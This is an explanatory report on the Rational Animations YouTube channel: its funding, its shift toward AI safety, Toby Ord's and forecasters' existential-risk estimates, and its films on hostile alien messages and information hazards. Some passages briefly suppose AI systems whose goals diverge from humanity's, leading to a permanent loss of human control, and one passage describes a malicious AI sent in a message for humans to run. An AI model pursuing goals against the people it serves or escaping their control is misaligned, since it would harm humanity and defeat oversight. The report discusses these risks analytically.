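# Rational Animations on pandemics and other existential risks besides AI

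## The channel and what it has published on risks other than AI

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that publishes animated explainers about reasoning, doing good and the long-term future of humanity. It began in 2021, and by August 2026 it had about 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*. Most of its recent films are about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its writers also mention pandemics, war, climate change and hostile messages from space, usually in passing. They do not appear to have made a video devoted to engineered pandemics (outbreaks of pathogens that people have deliberately altered or built) or nuclear winter (the global cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war).

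An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, a permanent dystopia, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Existential risk means the chance of such a catastrophe, or a threat that could cause one. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. The distinction matters a great deal to longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. If the future could hold vastly more people than the present, losing all of it would be far worse than even a very large disaster from which humanity recovers.

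### Founders, funders and outside authors

Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini founded the channel in February 2021. Ascani writes as "Writer" on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, and on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. That spring, Ascani's *Introducing Rational Animations* described a long-term mission of making high-quality videos about rationality and effective altruism, with fundraisers for charity if the channel succeeded. The plan did not include AI or any other particular risk. The first animated videos explained Bitcoin, the halo effect (the tendency to credit attractive people with other virtues) and the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take).

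In April 2021 the channel received a grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the movement grow. The grant went towards the animator's equipment, six months of salary and a new narrator. One forum reader worried that effective altruism would make enemies if it were publicly linked to the rationality community, and another wanted more rigorous arguments. Writer answered that the channel should have "its own legs", and soon removed mentions of effective altruism from its description.

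The channel then received much larger grants. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, gave it $1,000,000 in May 2023, having already supported it in November 2021. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) lists the funder's next grant, from February 2024, as €1,370,000 (about $1.5 million), but Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations video animation costs* lists it as €2,740,000 (about $3 million). The second figure is exactly double the first, so the funder may have enlarged the grant later. By September 2025, the channel had confirmed to Abramovitch and Austin (2025) that its grants totaled $4,395,132, as reported in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*.

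Open Philanthropy described the purpose of the 2023 and 2024 grants in the same words, listing "AI and AI risk" first, followed by rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. A film on engineered pandemics would fit that wording fairly well, though the stated purpose does not require one. The money came from a programme concerned with global catastrophic risks in general.

The US tax authorities granted the organisation tax-exempt status as a nonprofit in October 2024, according to Ascani's *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit…* (2026). It had a team of about 40 in April 2025, according to the channel description reproduced in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats*. Since March 2024, Rational Animations has also sold writing and animation services to outside clients.

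Outside authors contribute much to what the channel publishes, so it takes some care to tell whose opinion a given line expresses. Some films adapt essays, blog series or books. For others, a guest writes the first draft and Writer edits it, sometimes heavily. Allen Liu, who wrote most of two scripts on risk, came to the channel by winning its script-writing contest. Organisations have influenced films too. The Forethought Foundation, a research institute that the philosopher William MacAskill directed, asked for a video to mark the launch of his book *What We Owe the Future* and supplied an advance copy.

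### The videos that deal with existential risk

The channel took up the subject in 2021, after four animated videos on other topics, with an introduction to longtermism narrated by Robert Miles, who runs a separate YouTube channel about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want). Writer based the script on two papers. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue that in a wide class of decisions the best action is the one with the best effects on the far future. This goes further than plain longtermism, which makes the far future one key priority among others. In "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk does far more good than speeding up technological progress. Writer gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the total existential risk but does not divide it among pandemics, wars or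 other causes, so a viewer could finish the video without learning what might cause extinction.

Rational Animations released *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)* on 24 July 2022. It adapts a series of blog posts by Holden Karnofsky. Matthew Barnett wrote most of the script, Ajeya Cotra contributed several paragraphs, and Karnofsky reviewed it. Barnett, Cotra and Writer's *The Most Important Century* (2022) starts from economic history. Growth has sped up over thousands of years, and the steady few per cent a year of recent decades may be a pause in that trend. A machine that could copy productive people would set off explosive growth, because the copies would invent still better technology. Advanced AI could have a similar effect.

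Barnett briefly writes that civilisation might collapse into "endless wars, famines, and pandemics", or that humanity might go extinct, before returning to growth. In the accompanying description, Rational Animations attributed "most of the risk" in the coming transformation to AI.

The film about MacAskill's book followed in August 2022. Writer used it to correct the first longtermism video, whose most popular comment objected that nobody can tell what an action will do to the world in a million years. In the new script, Rational Animations called the objection reasonable and conceded that a vast future is not enough to establish longtermism, because people must also be able to improve that future predictably. This changed the argument and made concrete examples necessary. The main example is replacing fossil fuels with cleaner energy, which MacAskill values partly as protection against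 an unrecoverable collapse. The script spends one sentence on policies against deadly pandemics, mentioning them as another candidate that the book discusses at length.

*Could a single alien message destroy us?*, by Barnett and Writer, contains the channel's fullest argument about a risk other than AI. It describes a danger of passive SETI, the practice of listening for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations: a hostile civilisation could send instructions for something destructive. Barnett wrote the first draft and Writer restructured it. The film probably dates from late 2022. It appeared by September 2023 at the latest, since it is absent from the dated list of Writer's script posts that begins that month. Barnett and Writer say that extinction by this exact route is improbable, and they do not rank it among the greatest threats, although it has received more screen time than any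 other non-AI risk.

Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024) adapts a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky that uses contact with aliens as a thought experiment about superintelligent AI. Despite its title, the video does not address whether listening to space is safe.

Two later scripts by Liu, the first with Writer, cover other dangers. *S-Risks*, released on 4 May 2024, is about risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, known as s-risks. It presents researchers' case that such outcomes have a significant chance of occurring and that people can reduce that chance. Survival itself could be terrible in these outcomes, which overlap with the permanent dystopias that count as existential catastrophes. *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, released on 8 February 2025, is about information hazards, the risks that arise from the spread of true information.

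### No film on pandemics, nuclear war or climate change

None of these videos is mainly about a pandemic, nuclear war or climate change, and no others in the catalogue seem to be. The evidence is best for the period between 27 September 2023 and 19 July 2025, for which Writer's list gives the titles and dates of 18 films. The closest to a film about a pandemic is one from March 2024 on how deaths from diarrhoea fell, which is about public health rather than the collapse of civilisation.

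There is less evidence for the years before and after. In August 2026, OutlierKit used software to sort 48 of the channel's videos by topic. The largest groups were AI safety, with 16 videos, and a combined group for effective altruism, longtermism and global progress, with 12. The rest covered philosophical parables, cosmology, decision theory and mathematical simulations. No group was about pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate. The group of 12 could still include a single film on one of these subjects, and the count excludes anything released after mid-August 2026.

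The same analysis gives the channel 118 uploads, compared with the 46 vidIQ counted in April 2025. Most of the extra uploads are probably Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical clips, since OutlierKit estimates that the channel releases a full-length film only about once every three months. One of these clips may well mention pandemics, but it would hardly cover the subject.

A Happier World, a separate channel from Rational Animations, made the animated explainers some viewers may remember on engineered pandemics and on Ord's table of risks. *The Next Pandemic Could Be Worse, What Can We Do?* is its pandemic film.

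### The growing share of AI

Writer's list also shows the balance of topics over nearly two years. The count below leaves out announcements and requests for feedback.

| Period | Films | About AI | Subjects of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September to December 2023 | 5 | 2 | Extreme poverty, mind uploading, forecasting |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | Deaths from diarrhoea, s-risks, global progress |
| January to mid-July 2025 | 6 | 5 | Information hazards |

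The numbers are small and a few of the classifications are debatable. Three of the films in the AI column (*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, *That Alien Message* and *The King and the Golem*) are parables or stories that someone watching without context might not classify as AI videos. Without them, the counts in that column would be one, two and five, a steeper rise. A third of the videos in OutlierKit's sample belong to its AI safety group, so the first half of 2025 was also unusual compared with the channel's whole output.

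The makers' descriptions of the channel also shifted toward AI safety. Writer's 2021 announcement was about rationality and effective altruism. By April 2025 the channel page described the team as "particularly focused on AI Safety and AI Alignment", and in 2026 Ascani wrote of a "strong focus on AI safety". Outsiders also came to see it as an AI safety channel. Abramovitch and Austin included Rational Animations in their comparison of such channels, where it ranked eighth in viewing time per dollar. Abramovitch attributed the low rank to its costs, which he said exceeded those of all the other channels combined.

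The clearest case is *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, which Rational Animations released on 2 May 2025 in partnership with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. The film traces a path from today's chatbots to systems far more intelligent than all of humanity combined, and concludes that such systems would pose a significant risk of extinction. As with the MacAskill film, an outside organisation with a view to promote helped bring the video about. A biosecurity group could have done the same for engineered pandemics, but none seems to have tried.

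It is unclear how much the funding explains the change. Open Philanthropy was paying for videos about AI by 2023, but the channel had already called AI the main source of risk in July 2022, when its makers chose to adapt Karnofsky's series. The funder and the writers may simply have agreed. Audience demand looks like a weaker explanation. OutlierKit singled out two recent films as successes, and the one about AI, *What a 100-year-old horse teaches us about AI*, had fewer views in August 2026 (456,000) than *Do they know that we know that they know?*, a puzzle about common knowledge (659,000).

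## How large the risks are, and how they compare with AI

In its 2021 longtermism video, Rational Animations gives one figure for existential risk, Ord's 16 per cent, and uses it to support the claim that reducing that risk does more good than almost anything else people could do for the future. The claim comes from Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and depends less on the figure than on how long humanity might last.

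### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Writer begins the script by observing that science and well-being have improved for centuries. If they keep improving, people might one day live around countless stars. Bostrom supposes that an average star could sustain 10 billion people. With about 10 trillion stars, the Virgo supercluster (the cluster of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way) could hold 10^23 people at a time. Writer calls the assumptions somewhat conservative, since Earth alone already had almost 8 billion people.

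During each second of delay in settling those stars, 10^23 people could have been alive. Bostrom puts the loss at 100 trillion lives per second. The script does not derive this number, but a rough calculation comes within a factor of three. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, and 10^23 divided by 2.5 billion is 40 trillion.

That seems to make faster technological progress the best cause in the world, but Writer argues that preventing an existential catastrophe is better still. On a graph of human value over time, faster progress shifts the curve slightly to the left, adding the narrow strip between the old curve and the new one. A catastrophe removes everything under the curve from that date on. People might realistically speed up progress by years or decades, whereas the future they could lose may last billions of years. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one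 percentage point is worth as much as advancing technology by 10 million years.

Writer does not show the arithmetic, and one commenter on the effective altruism forum paused the video to reconstruct it. The commenter guessed that Bostrom was assuming a civilisation that lasts a billion years and reaches its full size quickly, so that nearly every year has the same value, V. The two gains are then:

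- one percentage point less risk: 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 × V = 10,000,000 × V
- progress that comes d years sooner: d × V

They are equal when d is 10 million.

V cancels out, so the number of people each star supports doesn't affect this comparison, which depends only on how long the future lasts. Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, that a typical species survives for about a million years. If humanity lasted only that long, a percentage point would be worth 10,000 years of faster progress, still far more than anyone could hope to achieve. Writer could therefore have reached the same ranking without assuming that humanity would settle space.

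The size of the future population matters when comparing efforts to prevent extinction with helping people alive today. Writer makes this comparison using expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If humanity has a 16 per cent chance of going extinct, the expected loss is 0.16 times the number of future lives. Writer adds that the benefits of speeding up technology or handing out malaria nets must be discounted in the same way, since no intervention is certain to work. But with 10^23 people at stake, even a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would save 100 trillion lives in expectation, more than any malaria charity could.

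### Objections to the astronomical numbers

The script includes one reply to Bostrom, based on the person-affecting view. People with this view care about those who are alive or will exist anyway, and see no loss when possible people never come into existence, so they leave the 10^23 out of the calculation. That leaves the chance that people alive now will enjoy the extremely long and good lives that future technology might allow. Avoiding a catastrophe and getting the technology sooner both raise that chance. Writer concludes that the two have about the same impact and that someone with this view should balance them.

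A commenter objected that this does not follow, because Writer had not asked how hard either goal is to achieve or how many people already work on it. This is a good objection, and it also applies to the main argument, because reducing risk by a percentage point may be worth 10 million years of progress and still be impossible to achieve.

Other commenters disliked the scale of the numbers. One, who had discussed longtermism with dozens of people, reported that a few found the strings of zeros absurd and began to suspect a trick. This commenter thought it more persuasive to offer a flourishing life for a few cents than for a trillionth of a penny. Another pointed out that Writer had left the question of whether people could ever settle the stars for a later video, although everything in this one seemed to depend on it. A third worried about fanaticism, the willingness to let a tiny probability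 of an enormous payoff override everything else, but thought the video mostly avoided it.

Writer answered that the channel's viewers probably liked technology, and that YouTube videos do better when they are as interesting as accuracy allows. Writer may be right about YouTube, but the critics had the better argument, because a risk as high as Ord estimated would alarm even someone who cared only about the next few generations.

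### Ord's one in six

The narration refers to a "16% probability of human extinction, as estimated by Toby Ord". Ord's estimate is a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind, not only extinction, in the next hundred years.

Writer took two attempts to correct this. The first commenter to notice a problem said the video did not make the period clear, but also called the figure a chance of extinction. Writer added a clarification to the video description that repeated the mistake. A second commenter then explained that Ord's estimate was not only for extinction, and suggested new wording to say that the figure for extinction alone might be lower and the figure for all time was higher. Writer pasted this into the description with two links about the concept, but did not change the narration.

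The slip hardly affects the expected value calculation, because a permanent dystopia would also destroy most of the value of the future. But it misleads viewers about how likely Ord thinks human extinction is.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord also divided the risk by cause.

| Cause | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
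| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Rational Animations appears to have used only the last row, so its viewers do not learn that Ord attributes more than half of the danger to AI, or that he considers engineered pandemics over thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord asked readers not to treat the figures as precise, because they were meant to "show the right order of magnitude". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* includes this caveat near the start.

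Ord explains in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that he multiplied two guesses to get the AI figure. He gives a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

The evidence on natural risks is firmer, because *Homo sapiens* has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If these risks had together carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk per century must be well below 1 per cent, and puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000.

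Engineered pathogens are too new for the track record to be reassuring in the same way. Ord rates their risk so much higher mainly because a weapons programme or a murderous cult could aim directly at mass death. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help them do that. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that little of the risk came from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more infectious to study it, because the results are not thousands of times worse than the wild strains. Four years later Ord listed the same research among the sources of extreme pandemics that Ord had found most worrying when writing the book. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, and they suggest that Ord did not reach the 1 in 30 by adding up separate estimates for each route.

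The table's figure for nuclear war covers only the damage that such a war might do directly. Ord separately estimates that wars between great powers add more than a percentage point to existential risk over the century, mostly by making other disasters more likely. That estimate is at least ten times the figure in the table.

### How the channel ranks AI

Rational Animations ranks AI first using arguments rather than numerical estimates. In the script based on Karnofsky's "most important century" series, Barnett passes quickly over war, famine and pandemics and presents AI as the technology that could do the work of the script's imaginary copying machine.

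The rest of the script is mostly about when such AI might arrive. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people in any occupation was 2061, but it was 2136 when the question was about automating all human labour. Cotra started from the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much trial and error a network of similar size would need to learn scientific work. It could need as little as a child's upbringing or as much as the whole of evolution. Using a range of possibilities between the two, Cotra estimated a 50 per cent chance that training such a system would be affordable by 2052.

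Experts polled in spring 2026 gave similar dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. The poll's definition was narrower than those in the script because it left out physical work.

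Little of the script is about the danger itself. Barnett compares the arrival of general AI to the arrival of humans, which "wasn't necessarily so great for the other animals", and explains that an AI might not share human values. Barnett gives no probability for this, a pandemic or a war. The script makes a reasonable case that AI could change the world more than anything else this century. But a technology can matter most for economic growth without being the most likely cause of extinction, and the script gives no argument for ranking AI above an engineered pathogen. The only basis for that ranking is the description's remark about where "most of the risk" lies.

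### What other forecasters think

Ord is one philosopher making judgement calls, so the conclusions of larger groups are also worth considering, although most of those groups were answering a different question.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The researcher Rose Hadshar and the institute describe four stages, in which participants made forecasts, read one another's reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and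 counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

Neither matches Ord's category. Ord thinks the Black Death may have killed one in ten people worldwide, which would put it at about the threshold for a catastrophe, but civilisation did not collapse even in Europe. A permanent dystopia would count as existential even if it killed no one.

The institute has since gathered two more sets of forecasts about catastrophes on the same scale. It polled a standing panel, made up largely of AI experts, in May and June 2026, and in September it published *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), with predictions from four leading AI models. The tournament's totals in the table come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and its AI figures come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*.

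| Respondents | Event | Period | Any cause | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 17% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% | 3% (AI experts only) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 9% | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 20% | 12% (AI experts only) |
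| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 10% | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | At least 10% of people die | By 2100 | 19% | 12.3% |

The figures for groups are medians. The experts surveyed in 2026 gave lower numbers than those surveyed in 2022, but they were different people from a different mix of fields, so the lower numbers don't necessarily mean that anyone became less worried.

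Ord's total is high even compared with the experts' 6 per cent for extinction, though part of the gap may arise because Ord also includes collapses and dystopias. The gap between experts and superforecasters is harder to explain, because both groups answered the same questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records do not settle the disagreement.

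Estimates of the risk from AI alone vary widely. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through their differences together. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Ord's estimate of 10 per cent, for the same kind of event over nearly the same period, is half the worried group's figure and about 80 times the sceptics'.

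AI's share of the total risk matters more for the channel's ranking. Dividing the superforecasters' median estimate for AI by their median for all causes is crude, but it puts AI at about a quarter of the risk of catastrophe and well over a third of the risk of extinction. This supports the channel's focus for a longtermist who cares above all about extinction, while someone who wants to prevent the next disaster that kills a billion people has more reason to look at wars and pandemics.

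The share also depends on how fast AI improves. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the 2026 panel considered a fast scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and a slow one, in which it remains a capable assistant. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the century's catastrophic risk to AI in the fast scenario and roughly 30 per cent in the slow one. "Most of the risk" is therefore a fair summary of expert opinion only if progress is rapid.

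### Pandemics and nuclear war

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the risks and found that none had changed enough to alter his rounded figures. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst scenario and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given level of emissions. A later comment posted under the talk, apparently also by Ord, revised the verdict on climate to "mixed". He judged that nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse. He saw no clear direction for pandemic risk. Companies had developed Covid vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but risky research continued much as before and language models might help more people to build weapons.

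Critics think Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics was too high. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the published evidence for such figures is thin, and that a pathogen would have to overcome great obstacles to kill everyone, including people in isolated places. Ord's own account allows for this doubt. He says armies have the resources to kill everyone but rarely a reason, while a cult with the motive would have far fewer resources. The tournament does little to settle the matter, because its questions about the worst pandemics appeared only in surveys before and after the main event, and just seven biorisk experts completed the second survey.

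The danger from nuclear war depends heavily on soot. To cause a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would have to rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Sagan and four colleagues described this danger in 1983. In 2022, a team led by Lili Xia estimated that the famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot rose high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Critics replied that the researchers had simulated fires with too little fuel.

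Even the more pessimistic models predict that some people would survive. Ord knows of no established way that a war with present arsenals would lead to extinction, and he guesses that humanity would survive one. Resolving the dispute over soot could therefore change the estimated chance of a catastrophe a great deal but leave Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 roughly the same.

A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* was less sure that humanity would survive. In October 2026 it named 17 threats to health, two of which could end humanity by 2100 in the most extreme scenarios: a nuclear war that caused global famine, and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Its experts considered both improbable, as Williams reported in *Humanity could become extinct by 2100* (2026). Climate breakdown threatened extinction only in later centuries, according to Cribb's *Human extinction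 'now possible' doctors warn* (2026).

The second threat belongs in two rows of Ord's table. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen, a forecaster could reasonably count the deaths under AI or under engineered pandemics. Some of the institute's panellists similarly wrote that AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others rejected this and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial on their own.

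## Dangerous information: alien messages and information hazards

A pathogen's design can be dangerous even as text, because someone might build it. Rational Animations has made two films about harmful information. *Could a single alien message destroy us?* is about instructions from a hostile alien civilisation, and a later film covers dangerous knowledge in general.

### How a message could be a weapon

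The first film opens with a story in which astronomers record a message from space containing instructions for a device, with no explanation of what the device does. They publish the instructions online, and engineers around the world race to build it. It turns out to be an antimatter bomb more powerful than a thousand hydrogen bombs, and anyone can make it from household materials. Some people call for censorship, but the instructions have already spread, and sooner or later somebody will use them.

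Barnett and Writer then call the story unrealistic, since there is probably no way to make such a bomb from household materials. They base their argument instead on the economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, which spread at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and occupy every star system they reach. The aliens' radio signals travel faster than their ships, so the region they have settled has a shell around it that their signals have reached but their settlers have not. Earth could be in such a shell now.

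The size of the shell depends on how fast the settlers travel. Suppose a civilisation starts broadcasting when it starts to expand, and its settlers move at a fraction v of the speed of light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the shell takes up 1 − v³ of the space that the signals have reached. That is 87.5 per cent if v is 0.5, 27 per cent if v is 0.9, and 3 per cent if v is 0.99. If aliens can travel almost as fast as light, few young civilisations will hear from them before they arrive.

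A civilisation that feared future competitors would have a motive to destroy them early, and a message would reach them long before a fleet could. The senders might be millions of years old and could spend centuries perfecting the message. Barnett and Writer consider a malicious AI a more realistic payload than a bomb. The recipients would build the AI themselves, as they do in *A for Andromeda*, a British television serial from 1961.

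Barnett and Writer give two reasons to expect alien senders to be hostile. First, evolution generally favours organisms that are expansionist and greedy for resources. Second, expansionist civilisations control more resources than quiet ones, so a message is more likely to come from them. One commenter disputed the first reason, arguing that a species that can cooperate well enough to build starships may be fairly peaceful. The second reason is stronger, since it would apply even if most civilisations did not expand. However, a civilisation can want more territory without wanting to kill everyone who hears its broadcasts.

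If Earth were in the shell of a civilisation that visibly altered its stars, that civilisation would probably look large in the night sky. Astronomers see nothing like this, so Barnett and Writer have to assume that the aliens leave traces too subtle for present instruments. Even then, it is odd that nobody has heard from a civilisation so eager to reach young rivals. Barnett suggested elsewhere that the senders might make the message detectable only to civilisations advanced enough to run their code, but largely agreed with readers who would find this far-fetched.

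Barnett and Writer call extinction by this route improbable without giving a figure, but Barnett had earlier tried to estimate the risk from listening. He was about 99 per cent sure that at least one of the counterarguments made it minimal. If none of them did, he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within a thousand years. Multiplying that by the remaining 1 per cent gives 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which Barnett called "highly non-robust". Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is one or two in 10,000 per century, about the same as Ord's estimate for natural pandemics.

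### Whether strangers could write such a message

Many readers doubted that aliens could write a harmful message for a civilisation they had never met. People who share no language can point at things they both see, but a signal from light years away offers nothing to point at. Programming languages and computer designs are full of arbitrary choices that aliens could not guess, and a few lost bits could ruin a program. One sceptic assigned a low probability to each step and estimated the overall probability at trillionths of a per cent.

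These difficulties matter less for the attack Barnett and Writer have in mind, in which people knowingly run the program or build the device, because the senders would do everything they could to be understood. The difficulties would be overwhelming if the senders wanted to take over the astronomers' own computers, because they would have to exploit a flaw in machines they had never seen.

A commenter on *Could a single alien message destroy us?* described how a message could carry an AI that humans would be able to run. It would begin with the first 50 prime numbers, followed by a short program that finds primes, a few more simple programs in the same language, and then the AI. Programmers could work out the language from the examples and run the AI on their own computers. Other commenters pointed to Lincos, a language that Hans Freudenthal designed in 1960 for talking to aliens, starting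 from mathematics.

The commenter expected dozens of people to have the AI running within 12 hours of publication. That seems much too fast, judging by A Sign in Space, a public exercise described in *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026). Thousands of volunteers extracted a simulated alien message from its signal within days, but nobody decoded the image it contained, a diagram of amino acids, for another year. Humans wrote that message, though they may not have tried to make it easy to decode.

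Sceptics also argued that a powerful AI would need more data than a message could carry, or more computing power than a hobbyist has. The second point is not very reassuring because, as Garrett observes, some large corporations have the computing power, AI expertise and receiving equipment to work on a signal themselves, and they have no obligation to disclose what they find.

The sceptics show that such an attack would be very hard, but it is difficult to be sure what a civilisation millions of years ahead of us could do. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, concluded that nobody could be certain of making a complex message safe. They still judged the risk very small and the potential benefit very large, and strongly encouraged people to read any message that arrived.

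### Whether to read a message

Barnett and Writer argue that the danger would be significant even if 90 per cent of alien civilisations were friendly. Meeting one of the other 10 per cent could be so terrible that humanity might do better not to listen until it has matured. A commenter on the effective altruism forum disagreed, arguing that humanity is already in danger from AI and that a friendly message could save it from that and other risks.

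This can be tested with a simple model in which reading a hostile message is always fatal and reading a friendly one removes every other existential risk. Let r be the chance of an existential catastrophe from those other risks. If 10 per cent of messages are hostile, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe if it reads the message and a chance of 1 − r if it ignores it, so reading is better whenever r is more than 10 per cent. The table uses Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for r.

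| Chance that the message is hostile | What a friendly message removes | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if people read it | Chance if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All other existential risk | 90% | 83% |
| 30% | All other existential risk | 70% | 83% |
| 10% | Only the risk from AI | 84% | 83% |

The first row supports the commenter. In the third row, a friendly message solves only the problem of AI. This removes the 10 percentage points of risk that Ord attributes to AI and leaves a risk of 1 in 15, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 14/15. Reading the message is still better than not reading it, but by less than one percentage point.

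The answer depends most on the share of messages that are hostile, which nobody knows. It could be much higher than the share of civilisations that are hostile. If each hostile civilisation reached four times as many listeners as each friendly one, the hostile 10 per cent would account for 31 per cent of messages received, and ignoring all messages would be safer. The commenter tentatively suggested that friendly messages might be common because civilisations in humanity's position could commit to sending only friendly ones. The case for reading is also stronger if most attacks would fail, as the sceptics expect.

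### A committee to review the message

Barnett and Writer want a committee to examine any confirmed message before the public sees it. The committee would debate whether to release the message or seal it away for at least a few decades, after which there would be another debate. Barnett and Writer do not propose to ban SETI, because they see practically no chance of persuading enough people.

Commenters on *Could a single alien message destroy us?* raised three objections. One thought a committee of experts was unlikely to outwit an advanced civilisation, because very few messages would be sophisticated enough to kill everyone yet obvious enough for the experts to catch. Another pointed out that anyone with a good enough receiver could record the same signal, so secrecy might last only a couple of years. A third worried that the committee's members, or whoever controlled them, could use alien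 technology to seize power, which could happen even if no alien ever sent a dangerous message.

Waiting is also risky. If Ord's risk is spread evenly over the century, there is a roughly 5 per cent chance of catastrophe during a 30-year wait to read a message. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, a 30-year review would be better than reading the message at once only if the committee caught nearly six in ten hostile messages and never blocked a friendly one. The commenter who doubted that the committee could catch any would have good reason to oppose the wait.

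### The SETI protocols

Barnett and Writer contrast their committee with a policy of releasing everything immediately and without review, which they describe as "precisely what the influential SETI Institute recommends", citing a document from 2010. They are right about the most important point, since the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection* include no step for checking whether information found in a signal is dangerous. Discoverers who confirm a signal must report it openly to the public, other scientists and the Secretary General of the United Nations, and include any information they have found in it.

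Some of the details are less accurate. The institute publishes the document on its website, but a study group of the International Academy of Astronautics adopted it, as Barnett and Writer also mention. The declaration is voluntary, and it tells scientists to verify the signal first, preferably with help from other observatories, and then share the data through publications, conferences and "other appropriate means", rather than flood the internet. Verification would take time, but it is meant to establish whether aliens sent the signal, so a dangerous message could easily pass.

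The same document is much stricter about replies. Signatories agree not to answer a signal without the consent of a broadly representative body such as the United Nations. The difference fits Barnett and Writer's complaint that people have paid far more attention to the risks of sending messages than of receiving them.

The International Academy of Astronautics has since replaced the 2010 text with its *Declaration of Principles* (2026), which took effect in June 2026. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) describe the revision, which began in 2022, in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*. In August 2025 they invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft, and 30 responded. Under the new declaration, discoverers should still publish "any detected information content", now in a peer-reviewed report. They should also store the data in at least two repositories in different parts of the world,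 which would make a harmful message even harder to withdraw. A sub-committee with experts in science, ethics, law and communication will give advice but cannot withhold anything.

The revision responded to other dangers, mainly deepfakes, online rumours and the harassment of researchers (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026). Cooper (2026) points out in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that the declaration has no legal force, so a government or company could ignore it.

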